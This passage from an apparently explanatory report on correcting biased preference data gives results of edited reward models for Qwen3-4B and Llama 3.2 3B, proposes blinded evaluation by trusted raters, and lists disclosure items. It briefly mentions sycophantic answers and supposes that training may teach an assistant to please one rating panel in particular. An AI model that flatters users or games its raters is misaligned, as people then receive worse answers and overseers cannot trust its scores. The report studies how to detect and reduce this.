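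| **Qwen3-4B** | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| **Llama 3.2 3B** | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| **Llama 3.2 3B** | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

The edits had raised this reward model's accuracy by 11 to 36 points on the three benchmarks. Both assistants became less wordy and less sycophantic, but the quality of Llama's answers did not improve. The ratings also come from an AI judge, which may have biases of its own.

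The developer should collect fresh trusted labels on the trained assistant's answers. It can train one assistant with the corrected reward model and another with the uncorrected one, have both answer the same new prompts, and show the answers to trusted raters in random order without saying which is which. With 400 pairs, the margin of error on the win rate is about 5 percentage points. A second panel should judge some of the pairs, because training may have taught the assistant to please the first panel in particular. Raters should also be able to describe anything that seems wrong, since a list of known biases won't include a new habit.

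### What to publish

Outsiders can't repeat most of these checks without information that only the developer has. Baker and colleagues hold surveys based on nonprobability samples to a higher standard of disclosure than surveys based on random samples. They ask researchers to state their assumptions and test them for every key estimate, since a model that works for one estimate may fail for another. They accept that some proprietary details can stay private, but they expect researchers to disclose the method.

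For a corrected preference dataset, that means publishing at least:

- **The trusted raters:** how many there were, how the developer recruited, trained and paid them, and the exact question they answered.
- **The pairs:** how the developer drew them, each pair's chance of selection, and how many the raters skipped.
- **The correction:** the formula, the weight on each source, any limits on the weights, and the effective sample size.
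- **Coverage gaps:** the languages, topics and groups with few or no trusted labels, and what the developer assumed about them.
- **Remaining disagreement:** how far the two panels differed, and how often the correction overrode a view that the crowd still held after seeing the facts.
- **Test results:** every planned check, including failures, with results for each group and topic.

If an AI judge supplied any labels, the developer should add its version, settings and full prompt. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for AI judges, also recommends reporting results beyond averages and the evaluation's limitations.

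Individual labels with pseudonymous rater identifiers are more useful than a summary because they let outsiders recalculate the correction under different assumptions. If privacy concerns prevent their release, the developer can release the table of crowd and trusted verdicts for each topic. Informal checks should also be documented. Eight of the ten researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed had informally checked some of their annotations by hand, but none had documented or published what they found.
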